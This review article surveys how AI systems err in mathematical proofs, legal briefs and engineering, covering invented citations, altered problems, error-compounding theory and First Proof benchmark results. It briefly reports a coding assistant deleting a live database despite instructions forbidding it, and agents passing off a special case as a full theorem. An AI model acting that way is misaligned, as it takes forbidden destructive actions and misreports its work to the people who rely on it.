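# Errors of AI systems in mathematics, law and engineering, and their consequences

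## What counts as a failure in mathematics, law and engineering

AI systems now draft mathematical proofs, court filings, computer code and engineering designs. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce new text. In *QED*, An, Ye and colleagues (2026) gave a team of these models 18 open research questions in mathematics and obtained complete new proofs for five, which specialists checked and accepted. But AI systems have also invented court cases that lawyers then cited in briefs, as in Mata v. Avianca (2023), and coding assistants have deleted live databases.

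Mathematics, law and engineering are formal domains, meaning fields with explicit rules that an outsider can use to show that a piece of work is wrong. Practitioners in all three build on each other's results, so thousands of later results may depend on a single lemma, precedent or software library. A paper's authors, the attorney who signs a brief, and the engineer who approves a drawing or software release are responsible for its content even if a machine drafted it.

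### What settles correctness

A mathematical claim must be proved by a chain of steps, each of which follows from axioms, definitions or earlier theorems. One bad step makes the proof invalid, even if the theorem is true.

In law, a lawyer supports a proposition with an authority, usually a statute or an earlier decision. *Position* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026), a paper on how to evaluate legal AI, sets five conditions for that support. The authority must exist, support the proposition, apply to the court and the facts at hand, be current, and carry the legal weight the writer gives it (a dissenting opinion, for instance, binds nobody). The paper's example is a person who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether there are 30 days to appeal. Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure does set a 30-day limit, but it is the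 wrong rule here because Rule 4(a)(1)(B) allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. This mistake would only make the person hurry, but telling someone in a case between private parties that they have 60 days could make them miss the deadline.

A lawyer may ask a court to extend or change the law, provided that the brief states the present law accurately and discloses opposing authority. Losing a case does not count as an error. For Taranukhin and Shwartz, the failure is presenting the proposed extension as law that already binds the court.

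An engineer's work is correct when it meets its requirements, but the requirements themselves may be badly written. Engineers also accept a stated rate of failure, which would make no sense for a proof. For example, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

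### Answers, actions and harm

A language model can work as a reasoner, which produces an argument or answer for someone else to use, or as an agent, which uses tools to take actions such as running commands or changing files. A model becomes an agent through a harness, a program that calls it repeatedly, gives it tools and checks its output. A person can check a reasoner's answer before acting on it, but an agent's mistake takes effect before anyone reads about it. For example, an assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. Rabanser and colleagues, who recount the incident, conclude that people may tolerate unpredictable failures on one task in ten from an assistant, but not from a system that works alone.

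Errors and harms should be counted separately. If a draft memo gives the wrong deadline for an appeal and a colleague corrects it, the error causes no harm. But the client can lose the chance to appeal if the same wrong date goes into the office diary. How serious the harm is depends on who relied on the mistake and whether anyone can undo the result.

### Seven kinds of error

The examples in this table are invented.

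| Kind of error | Mathematics | Law | Engineering and software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication: citing a case, theorem, quotation or fact that does not exist | A proof relies on the "Hartwell–Osei lemma"; there is no such lemma | A brief cites a decision that no court gave | Code calls a library function that nobody ever wrote |
| Misrepresentation: citing a real source for something it does not say | A proof applies a theorem to all continuous functions; the theorem covers only differentiable ones | A brief cites a real case on late delivery for a rule about faulty goods | A report cites a real building standard for a load limit that the standard does not contain |
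| Unsupported step: asserting, without proof or authority, a claim the argument depends on | "Clearly the series converges", where convergence is the hard part | A brief asserts that the defendant owed a duty of care and argues only about its breach | A foundation design assumes firm soil; nobody surveyed the site |
| Altered problem: correctly answering a different, usually easier, question | The task concerns all integers; the proof covers the positive ones | The client is a contractor; the advice fits an employee | The task is to speed up a search; the new code is faster only on sorted lists |
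| Specification mismatch: passing a formal check that does not express what people wanted | The formal definition of "prime" fits no number at all, so the theorem is true and empty | Software confirms that every citation exists; a higher court has overruled two of the cases | A sorting program passes the test "output is in order" by returning an empty list |
| Destructive action: an agent's step that damages a live system and is hard to undo | — | An agent tidying a firm's archive deletes files that a court ordered the firm to keep | An agent repairing a test wipes the live customer records |
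| Propagated error: one mistake carried into later steps or other people's work | A wrong sign in Lemma 2 spoils Theorems 5 and 6 | A second brief copies a misquotation from the first | A part drawn in inches goes into an assembly drawn in centimetres |

AI systems often alter the problem they are asked to solve. In *Magenta* (2026), an automated judge traced the causes of 14 errors that a small model, K2-Horizon-7B, made on problems from a 2026 mathematics competition. Four came from misreading or miscopying the input, as when the model solved a problem for N = 1,000 instead of N = 10,000. Another four were unsupported steps, and only three were slips in arithmetic, algebra or counting. Fourteen errors by one small model are weak evidence about large ones, but An and colleagues found the same failure in coding agents built on much stronger models. These agents would change a quantifier or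 restrict the domain, then present the special case as the full theorem. The change can be as small as a missing absolute value sign. In an example from *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a test suite for advanced proofs, a model wrote x > M where the problem had |x| > M, and so never dealt with large negative values of x.

A citation checker can't catch an unsupported step, because there is no citation to look up. In *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026) examined eight proofs by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a mid-tier model. The proofs answered questions from First Proof, a set of ten research problems that mathematicians put to AI systems. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee confirmed no fabricated citations, but all eight proofs depended on an unsupported claim.

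### Two bad citations in one brief

Suppose a tenant's lawyer has an AI system write a brief about a deposit the landlord has kept, and the brief relies on two cases. The first, *Marlow v. Fenwick Lettings*, does not exist. The second, *Ames v. Corder*, is real, but the court decided a dispute over a commercial lease and did not rule on residential leases.

A clerk who searches a legal database for *Marlow* finds nothing, or finds a different case at that volume and page, which is almost enough to show that the citation is false. But free databases have gaps. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) reports that 132 genuine citations in its test material returned no result from CourtListener, a free archive of US opinions, and that one AI checker wrongly flagged 65.9% of them. The clerk therefore needs to search a second database, probably a paid one.

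*Ames* passes every such search because the name, court, year and page all match, and the opinion does discuss deposits. To catch the problem, someone has to obtain the opinion, read enough of it to see what the court decided, and compare that with the sentence in the brief. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson make the same distinction in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* A lookup finds non-existent cases and mismatched names, but finding wrong page numbers, misquotations and misstated holdings requires the opinion itself.

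Measurements also show this gap. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) planted errors in real legal texts and gave them to fourteen model configurations, together with the cited material. The models caught 93–100% of the citations that pointed to an unrelated case. When only the page number within the right case was wrong, they caught 37–61% in court opinions and 52–83% in briefs. A changed page number is a rough proxy for a misread holding, and the tested models have since had successors. Invented quotations fall between fabrication and misrepresentation, because they are fabricated but detecting them takes the same reading as detecting a misrepresentation. For example, Verma reproduces a filing that cites *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* correctly but quotes words that the opinion does not contain.

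In an American court, reading the cited cases is the lawyer's job. Most states pattern their rules on the American Bar Association's Model Rules. Under the duty of candour towards the court (Rule 3.3), a lawyer may not knowingly make a false statement of law, and must disclose controlling authority that goes directly against the client if the other side has not done so. Rule 1.1 requires competence. A lawyer who cites a case is telling the court that it supports the point, and Verma reads the two rules together as requiring the lawyer to verify this before filing. Liu and colleagues point out that if the lawyer skips the check, opposing counsel, clerks and judges have to do it. People without a lawyer often lack access to the commercial databases. In Canada, by contrast, a tribunal described checking that a case exists as "a simple search on CanLII", the country's free database of judgments.

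### What a proof assistant checks

A proof assistant is a program that checks whether a proof written in its own language follows from its axioms. In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, the user writes the theorem and its proof, and a core program called the kernel rejects the proof if it finds a gap or a false step. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means. The kernel checks only validity, so a person still has to read the formal statement and decide whether it matches the theorem that mathematicians had in mind. This is especially important after autoformalisation, in which an AI system translates ordinary mathematical text into the proof assistant's language. The manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious code. In its strictest procedure, a person writes the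 theorem statement in a trusted file, and a separate tool checks the submitted proof against that statement.

Software can have a valid proof and still fall short of what people wanted. kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* describes lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. Testing then revealed two bugs. One exposed the program to denial-of-service attacks. The post, as quoted by jmason.ie (2026), describes this bug as "a missing specification", meaning that the relevant property was never proved because nobody had stated it. The other bug was in the C++ code that Lean programs run on.

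The checker can also be wrong. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) records a July fix for a fault that let a crafted program make the kernel accept any theorem. According to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the discovery began with an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. The developers pushed a fix one hour after receiving the report. In September a security company showed Lean 4.33.1 putting check marks beside a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) traces this to a fault outside the kernel. Computer Things, a software newsletter, rates bugs in the prover as much rarer than every other way verified code goes wrong.

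### Silent errors and unreliable systems

An error is visible once someone other than its author has found it and can demonstrate it. It is silent while people rely on it without noticing it. Silent errors are much older than AI. When Liu and colleagues ran their citation checker on appellate briefs from 2012 to 2021, it found more than ten mistakes that the researchers had not planted. One brief gave volume 216 of a law reporter for a case in volume 276, an apparently harmless slip that had been in the court's files for years. The number of visible errors can therefore rise because there are more mistakes or because people check more.

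A single accuracy score also does not show whether a system fails on the same tasks each time. Suppose two systems attempt each of ten tasks five times. The steady system solves the same eight tasks in every run and always fails the other two. The erratic system solves each task in four runs out of five, and nobody can predict which run will fail. Both average 80%. Capability is the best a system can do, and by that measure the erratic system is better because it solved all ten tasks at least once. Reliability is how consistently a system is right across repeated runs and varied cases, and by that measure the steady system is better because it solved eight tasks every time, while the erratic system failed at least once on every task.

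Rabanser and colleagues measure the difference by computing (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of runs that succeed. The result is 1 if all runs have the same outcome and 0 if half succeed and half fail. Averaged over the ten tasks, the steady system scores 1 and the erratic system scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. A system that failed every run would also score 1, so the score means little without the system's accuracy.

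Which system is better depends on what checks its output. If a proof assistant checks the output against a sound formal statement, the erratic system is preferable, because the user can run it again until a proof passes. A live database has no comparable protection, so a firm would do better with the steady system there, once it had learnt which two tasks to keep for people.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They found low consistency throughout and only small gains in overall reliability, while accuracy rose faster. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The tasks were general office-style assistance and simulated customer service, with one harness for each, so the results may not apply to mathematical proofs or legal briefs.

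### Where the evidence comes from

Theory can explain why errors arise and how they accumulate over many steps, but its results hold only under its assumptions and don't give an error rate for ordinary practice. Controlled tests give error rates, but only for tasks with known answers and for models that may be out of date within months. The answer keys can also be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 of the 50 airline tasks in one test set because earlier work had found errors in them. In most experiments on error detection, people or programs look for mistakes that researchers have planted, and Liu and colleagues warn that results from partly artificial errors may not generalise to real filings.

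Audits of published AI mathematics examine real work, but only work that someone thought fit to publish. Court records are public and often detailed, but they include only the mistakes that an opponent or a judge noticed. They do not show how many AI-assisted filings were sound or how many contained errors that nobody noticed. Case reports from software and engineering can trace a failure almost command by command, but the account often comes from one of the parties, and people seldom report minor failures, such as an agent deleting a scratch file.

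## Theoretical accounts of why the errors arise and accumulate

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns the statistical patterns of a huge body of text. In post-training, developers adjust it to be more useful and, usually, to make fewer false statements. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that pretraining produces false statements even when the text contains no errors, and that the usual ways of grading models then make them less likely to answer "I don't know".

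### Why pretraining produces falsehoods

The argument about pretraining starts with a sorting task. Someone mixes valid statements with an equal number of plausible errors, and a classifier has to label each one. Any language model can do this job, because it assigns a probability to every statement. If the probability is above a fixed threshold (one divided by the number of possible errors), the label is "valid". Kalai and colleagues prove that

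error rate in generating ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements and E the number of possible errors, so V/E is tiny when possible errors far outnumber valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and the share of genuine text that those statements make up. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, since a model with a large gap could improve its training score just by rescaling its probabilities. If both terms are negligible, a model that mislabels 10% of the statements will make errors in at least 20% of the statements it generates.

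Some facts follow no pattern, so a model cannot infer them from other facts. A person's name does not reveal their birthday, so a model that has not learnt the date must spread its probability over all the possible dates, nearly all of which are wrong. For such facts, the error rate after pretraining should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items seen once in a sample to estimate how much remained unseen.

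The volume and page number of a little-cited court decision seem to follow no pattern that a model can learn, and the same is true of the number of a lemma in an obscure paper. The rules of logic are a learnable pattern, so Kalai and colleagues attribute errors such as a false step in a proof to a poor model rather than missing facts. For example, when asked ten times how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3, while DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelt the word and counted one.

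The theorem applies only to models straight after pretraining. Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that all language models must hallucinate, since a program that had a database of answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never do so. They also leave out errors that depend on what the user meant but did not write, including those on many altered problems.

In an earlier version of the theory, which Kalai published with Santosh Vempala in 2024, a "fact" is anything the source documents could contain, whether or not it is true (*Innovation*, 2026). Repeating a mistake from Wikipedia would therefore not count as a hallucination, but producing a correct new theorem would.

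### Why grading rewards a guess

Post-training could teach a model to abstain, but most tests give no credit for it. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used benchmarks, including Omni-MATH for mathematics and SWE-bench for software repairs. Nine of them graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know".

Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 of 100 questions. One leaves the remaining 30 blank and scores 70. The other guesses on all 30, gets 6 right and scores 76. It has also made 24 false statements, which the score does not show. A developer who trains or selects models by this score will prefer the one that guesses.

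A penalty for wrong answers changes the result. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and let a wrong answer cost t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. A model that is right with probability p can expect to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

by answering. Answering pays if this is above zero. Multiplying through by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. The model should answer only when its confidence exceeds the threshold.

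With t = 0 there is no penalty, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right is worth making. With t = 0.5 a wrong answer costs 1 point, so the model should answer only if it is more likely right than wrong. A guess with a 30% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. In the example above, the model that guessed would drop from 76 points to 52, while the cautious model would still score 70. At t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, which may be closer to how a lawyer would weigh a false citation against a useful one.

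Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in the instructions for each question. They want this done in the mainstream benchmarks because developers could ignore a separate hallucination test. A search tool does not remove the problem, because right-or-wrong marking still favours guessing when the search finds nothing conclusive.

This argument about incentives doesn't measure how many of a model's falsehoods come from grading, but OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 are consistent with it. On multiple-choice questions, the model's stated probabilities closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards good outputs, and matched it less closely afterwards. The plots can't show whether right-or-wrong marking caused the change.

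### How small errors multiply

A proof or a coding task has many steps, so even a low error rate per step can make the whole task fail. If each step is right with probability 0.99, errors are independent and any error causes failure, the probability of completing n steps is 0.99ⁿ. A check that catches and repairs nine errors in ten reduces the error rate per step from 1% to 0.1%.

| Steps | Success without the check | Success with the check |
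|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

With the check, a task can be about ten times as long for the same chance of success, but that chance still falls as the task gets longer. The calculation also assumes that the check never changes a step that was already right.

The computer scientist Yann LeCun used this multiplication as a general objection to language models. They are autoregressive, meaning that they produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each conditioned on those before it. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes his slide: if each token has a chance e of leaving the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, "assuming independence of errors". *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that LeCun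 has since called independence a strong assumption.

The more important assumption in LeCun's argument is that no error can be undone. *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that a model reasoning in text can write down a wrong answer, then notice and correct it, so the chance of error can fall as the text grows. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but asks whether it describes systems that work with a verifier. When a proof assistant rejects a false step, the model can try another, so the mistake delays the proof but does not ruin it. LeCun's formula fits best where nothing checks the intermediate steps, as in a long legal argument that nobody reads until it is finished.

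### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied similar reasoning to agents. His data came from METR, a research organisation that gives agents software and research tasks and rates each task by how long it takes a person. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human time, on which it succeeds half the time. Ord proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every human-minute of a task. Its success rate on a task of length t is then

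S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

where T is the 50% horizon. T works like the half-life of a radioactive substance: an agent with a one-hour horizon succeeds on 25% of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks. Setting S(t) to 0.8 gives t/T = ln 0.8/ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. The 99% horizon should be about one seventieth.

METR's measured 80% horizons were shorter than a constant failure rate would predict. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in Ord's data, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered the difference from the prediction to be within the noise. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) put the 80% horizon at a quarter to a sixth of the 50% horizon across models. The gap was much larger for Claude Opus 4.5, a later model. On METR's original suite, its 50% horizon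 was 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09, whereas a constant failure rate would have predicted an 80% horizon of 93 minutes.

Uneven task difficulty could produce such a gap even if the failure rate stayed constant within each task, as Ord noted in a footnote. Suppose that half the tasks of every length are easy for an agent and half are hard, and that its half-life is 16 hours on the easy ones and 1 hour on the hard ones. Across all tasks, its 50% horizon is then about 3 hours and its 80% horizon about 40 minutes, a ratio of 0.22. Failures on the hard tasks pull average success below 80% within the first hour, while successes on the easy tasks keep it above 50% for much longer. A greater difference between the two kinds of task lowers the ratio further.

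In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord gave up the assumption of a constant failure rate. A reanalysis of METR's data had used the Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter, k, for how the failure rate changes over time. The rate is constant if k is 1 and falls if k is below 1. Every AI model had a k below 1, mostly near 0.6, and people had a k of about 0.37. Ord concluded that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. He still could not explain why Claude Opus 4.5 had a k similar to that of other models despite the unusual gap between its time horizons.

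Zhao (2026) argues in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that this conclusion does not follow from the curve. Zhao proves that a curve of METR's usual type is compatible with failure rates that fall, stay constant or rise within each task if its 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon. Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon is well under a quarter of its 50% horizon.

Repeated runs of the same task can help separate these cases. If the failure rate is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is exactly as hard as succeeding once at a two-hour task of the same kind, even when some tasks are easier than others. If the rate falls during a task, the equally hard single task is longer than two hours, and if the rate rises, it is shorter. Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs and found no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model. For the five strongest models in the original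 release, including Claude Opus 4.5, the estimates pointed to a rising rate.

The second finding is fragile. In METR's newer release, it held for three of the five strong models that Zhao could test on runs from separate batches. It held for none of ten models when Zhao kept only tasks that METR had timed with real people. Zhao also assumes that difficulty varies in the same way at every task length, and says that AI assistants did much of the mathematical derivation. Other evidence also supports uneven difficulty. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. A given agent therefore completes many tasks either nearly always or nearly never.

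Even a genuine rise in Zhao's measure could mean either that agents become more error-prone as they work or that long tasks are harder for them than the time humans take would suggest. METR's data can't distinguish between these explanations, because none of its tasks come in different lengths.

### Errors that lead to more errors

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested models on a task that could be made any length. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers between −99 and 99 to common words. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even Qwen3-32B, the best of the first group tested, was wrong more than half the time within 15 turns.

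Accuracy per turn also fell, so a constant error rate would not explain the accumulated errors. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right amount to whatever total it already had, so an earlier mistake in the total could not account for the decline. To find the cause, they rewrote the record of earlier turns to include a chosen share of wrong answers and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free record, accuracy was somewhat below its starting level, though it barely dropped for very large models. Accuracy was lower when the record contained more errors, and greater size did not prevent this. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. Their explanation is that models learn to continue a text in the way it has been going, so a text full of mistakes makes another mistake likely.

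If so, a wrong lemma can lead to unrelated mistakes further down the page, as well as spoiling the theorems that rest on it.

In 2025, versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering already showed no self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. In models without that training, deleting the earlier turns reduced the effect, but telling the models to check their own answers did not eliminate it. In a separate test, Sinha and colleagues asked models to add up as many numbers as possible in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet 432, while large models that answered without reasoning failed at about six. These models are now old, and the adding task is far simpler than a software project, but the results show that errors can build up at different rates in different systems.

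Small gains in accuracy also matter more on long tasks than on short ones. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% allows a task ten times as long, as in the table above, but raises the score on a test of single steps by only 0.9 percentage points.

### Splitting a task and taking votes

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) removed nearly all the history from the model's prompts. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. The system prompted gpt-4.1-mini, a small model, for one move at a time, giving it only the strategy, the current position and the previous move. For each move, it sampled answers until one led every other by three votes, discarding very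 long or badly formatted answers because they were more likely to be wrong. The system made all the moves without an error.

Meyerson and colleagues give a formula for why this works. If each vote is right with probability p and there is a single wrong alternative, the right answer wins by a lead of k votes with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

If each move is correct with probability p = 0.999, a system without voting has practically no chance of completing a million moves without an error. With a required lead of three votes, the system picks a wrong move about once in a billion steps and completes the whole task about 99.9% of the time. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so longer tasks need few extra votes per step. Voting on stretches of several moves is much less efficient, because two correct attempts must match move for move and one wrong move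 spoils the whole stretch.

The result shows that long chains of model outputs do not have to fail, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary work. The prompt contained the strategy, and a short conventional program can solve the same puzzle. The researchers also knew in advance what counted as a step, and each step had one right answer. Legal arguments can rarely be divided into steps like these.

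### When errors are shared

Voting also depends on the right answer being the most common one. If p is 0.4 in the formula above, a lead of three votes reduces the chance of a correct result to 23%, and a lead of ten reduces it to under 2%. Suppose that most runs of a model misread *Ames v. Corder*, the invented case on a commercial lease, as a ruling on residential deposits. Collecting more votes would make the misreading look better supported.

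Meyerson and colleagues encountered a mild form of this problem. In two trial runs on 10,000 sampled moves, no move was wrong both times, as expected if errors are independent. In the full task, however, some moves were unusually difficult, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. If the harness had accepted the long and badly formatted answers, the first two votes would both have been wrong on many more moves than expected by chance.

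Different models do not necessarily make independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Agreement was substantially higher among accurate models, and among models that shared a developer or a base architecture. On a question with four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Some agreement beyond that is expected because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, but shared errors make a second model less useful for catching the first one's mistakes, whatever their cause.

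*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026), a theoretical paper, treats the million-step result as a case of agents checking each other's work. Its main model leaves out debate, in which models argue with each other, because a message in a debate can be wrong but confidently worded and persuasive.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), a study led from the AI company Anthropic, separates the errors that repetition can remove from those it cannot. It uses a standard statistical identity:

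error = bias² + variance

A system's error can be split into bias, a consistent tendency towards a particular wrong answer, and variance, the random scatter between attempts. Suppose the correct load for a beam is 10 tonnes, and one system always answers 12 while another answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half. Both have a mean squared error of 4, but it comes entirely from bias in the first system and entirely from variance in the second. Averaging many of the second system's answers gives about 10, while averaging the first system's answers still gives 12.

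The study calls the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence". It compares failures dominated by bias to the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal, and failures dominated by variance to industrial accidents. In an artificial test environment, variance came to account for most of the error as models grew larger. This is compatible with the finding that accurate models share their mistakes, because the first result concerns repeated attempts by a single model and the second concerns different models. Most of METR's sets of repeated runs were unanimous, which suggests that a large part of the error on many real tasks is systematic. An engineer can easily test for this by having a model run the same calculation several times. Voting may help if the answers differ, but answers that agree may still all be wrong, and detecting that requires a check that does not rely on the same model.

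## Controlled tests of mathematical proofs

The most thorough way to check a proof written in ordinary mathematical prose is to have an expert read it line by line. First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, tested AI systems in three rounds, called batches, during 2026. Each batch had ten questions from mathematicians' own research. The mathematicians had already proved the answers but not published them, so no AI system could look them up.

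### From public experiment to benchmark

In February, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues posted the first ten questions of *First Proof* (2026) with encrypted answers and invited anyone to try them. Most were lemmas from larger works, with known proofs of about five pages or less. The organisers set no grading scheme and wrote that the list should not be considered a benchmark.

The results are hard to interpret. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, public models such as GPT-5.2 Pro wrote confident proofs for all ten problems, but only two held up under expert review. OpenAI used a model that was still in training and claimed that at least five of its proofs were probably right, then raised the number to six. Mathematicians soon found possible holes in at least one of the six. OpenAI's *first proof submissions* discloses that, for some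 problems, people at the company chose the best of a few attempts, so the results do not show how often the model would have succeeded alone. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that AI systems collectively solved at least six of the ten problems, but that some solutions were nearly impossible to vet and nobody could be sure how much people had helped.

For the second batch, the organisers ran every system themselves, with no human input and a 24-hour limit. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses from academic teams. ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, and the Moonshot Harness, from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), relied mainly on the same OpenAI model. Momus, from Princeton, used Gemini 3.1 Pro.

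The four systems produced 39 solutions. ProofCouncil did not answer Problem 6 because of errors at OpenAI's servers. About 30 expert referees graded the solutions, two or three to each, without knowing which system had written them. They could call a solution essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. Revisions to correct a mathematical error counted as minor if the referee judged that a specialist could be trusted to fix it without a second review.

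The editors judged 5 solutions essentially flawless, asked for minor revisions to 12 and major revisions to 3, and rejected 19. The first two grades counted as a pass. Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution, but 22 of the 39 solutions failed. ProofCouncil produced passing solutions to six problems, ChatGPT and the UCLA harness to five each, and Momus to one. The Momus team reported that technical faults had corrupted its run.

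An answer could pass without being complete. Problem 3 was to find the probabilities p for which a certain inequality about weighted coin flips holds. The mathematicians who set the problem suspect that the inequality holds for every p up to 1/3, but their proof covers only p ≤ 10⁻⁴⁶. ProofCouncil proved the inequality for p = 1/k, with k any positive whole number, and for p = 2/k when k is at least 6. It also gave counterexamples for every p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. The referees passed this partial answer, and the result for 2/k appears to be new.

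### The third batch

First Proof (2026) tested five systems between 2 and 5 October and published the results of the third batch on 14 October. According to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran without a harness. The academic harnesses ProofCouncil and MerLean also used GPT-6 Astra, ProofCouncil with several other models and MerLean with GPT-6.1 Sol. Anthropic's harness, Siege, used Claude Opus 5.5, and Humanize used Kimi K3, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run.

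ProofCouncil answered nine problems correctly and GPT-6 Astra seven. Every problem had a correct solution from at least one system, ignoring faults in citation and writing. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) relays the other scores: MerLean answered four correctly, Siege answered three correctly and declined five, and Humanize answered none correctly.

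A harness can improve or worsen a model's results. ProofCouncil and MerLean both used GPT-6 Astra, but ProofCouncil solved two more problems than Astra alone and MerLean solved three fewer. ProofCouncil's run cost $1,888 and Astra's cost $36, so each extra problem cost about $926.

| | First batch | Second batch | Third batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results published | February 2026, informally | 10 June 2026 | 14 October 2026 |
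| Length of known proofs | About 5 pages or less | At most 8 pages | At most 12 pages |
| Who ran the systems | Participants | Organisers | Organisers |
| Grading | Public discussion | One of four grades | Separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution, on a scale from −1 to 1 |
| OpenAI's entry | Claimed six, unconfirmed | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| ProofCouncil | — | 6 of 10, one missing | 9 of 10 |
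| Cost of OpenAI's entry | — | $117 | $36 |

These results can't be added together, because the problems, systems and grading all changed. Even the comparison between June and October depends on which answers count as correct. According to First Proof's announcement of the third batch, ProofCouncil got two more correct answers than in the second, which implies seven in June, but the editors judged only six correct. The announcement may count Problem 6, which the organisers thought ProofCouncil would plausibly have solved without the server errors. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gives "six or seven" for ProofCouncil and four to five for ChatGPT, because some answers were on the border of minor revisions.

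Ten problems are also too few to measure progress precisely. If each batch were a random sample of research problems, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would be about 24% to 76% with five correct answers out of ten, and about 40% to 89% with seven.

### Routine detail and missing steps

The second-batch referees often found that a solution covered the routine parts in meticulous detail but skimmed over the hardest step. ChatGPT's answer to Problem 8, on matroids (structures that generalise linear independence), was clear and covered the easy material at length. In place of the crucial step, it had one vague paragraph that appealed to standard arguments and cited important works with no bearing on the claim. The UCLA harness's solution to Problem 9, which passed, included an explanation that (d − 1) − b = d − b − 1. The amount of detail is thus a poor guide to whether a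 proof is right. Someone with little time to check an AI proof should first work out which step makes the problem hard, then read that step.

False citations often covered gaps in the proofs. On Problem 3, the UCLA harness and ChatGPT each relied on two lemmas that they attributed to published work, but the cited sources did not contain them. The referees found a counterexample to one of the UCLA lemmas. They also pointed out that one of ChatGPT's lemmas was slightly stronger than a form of Csóka's conjecture, which is still open.

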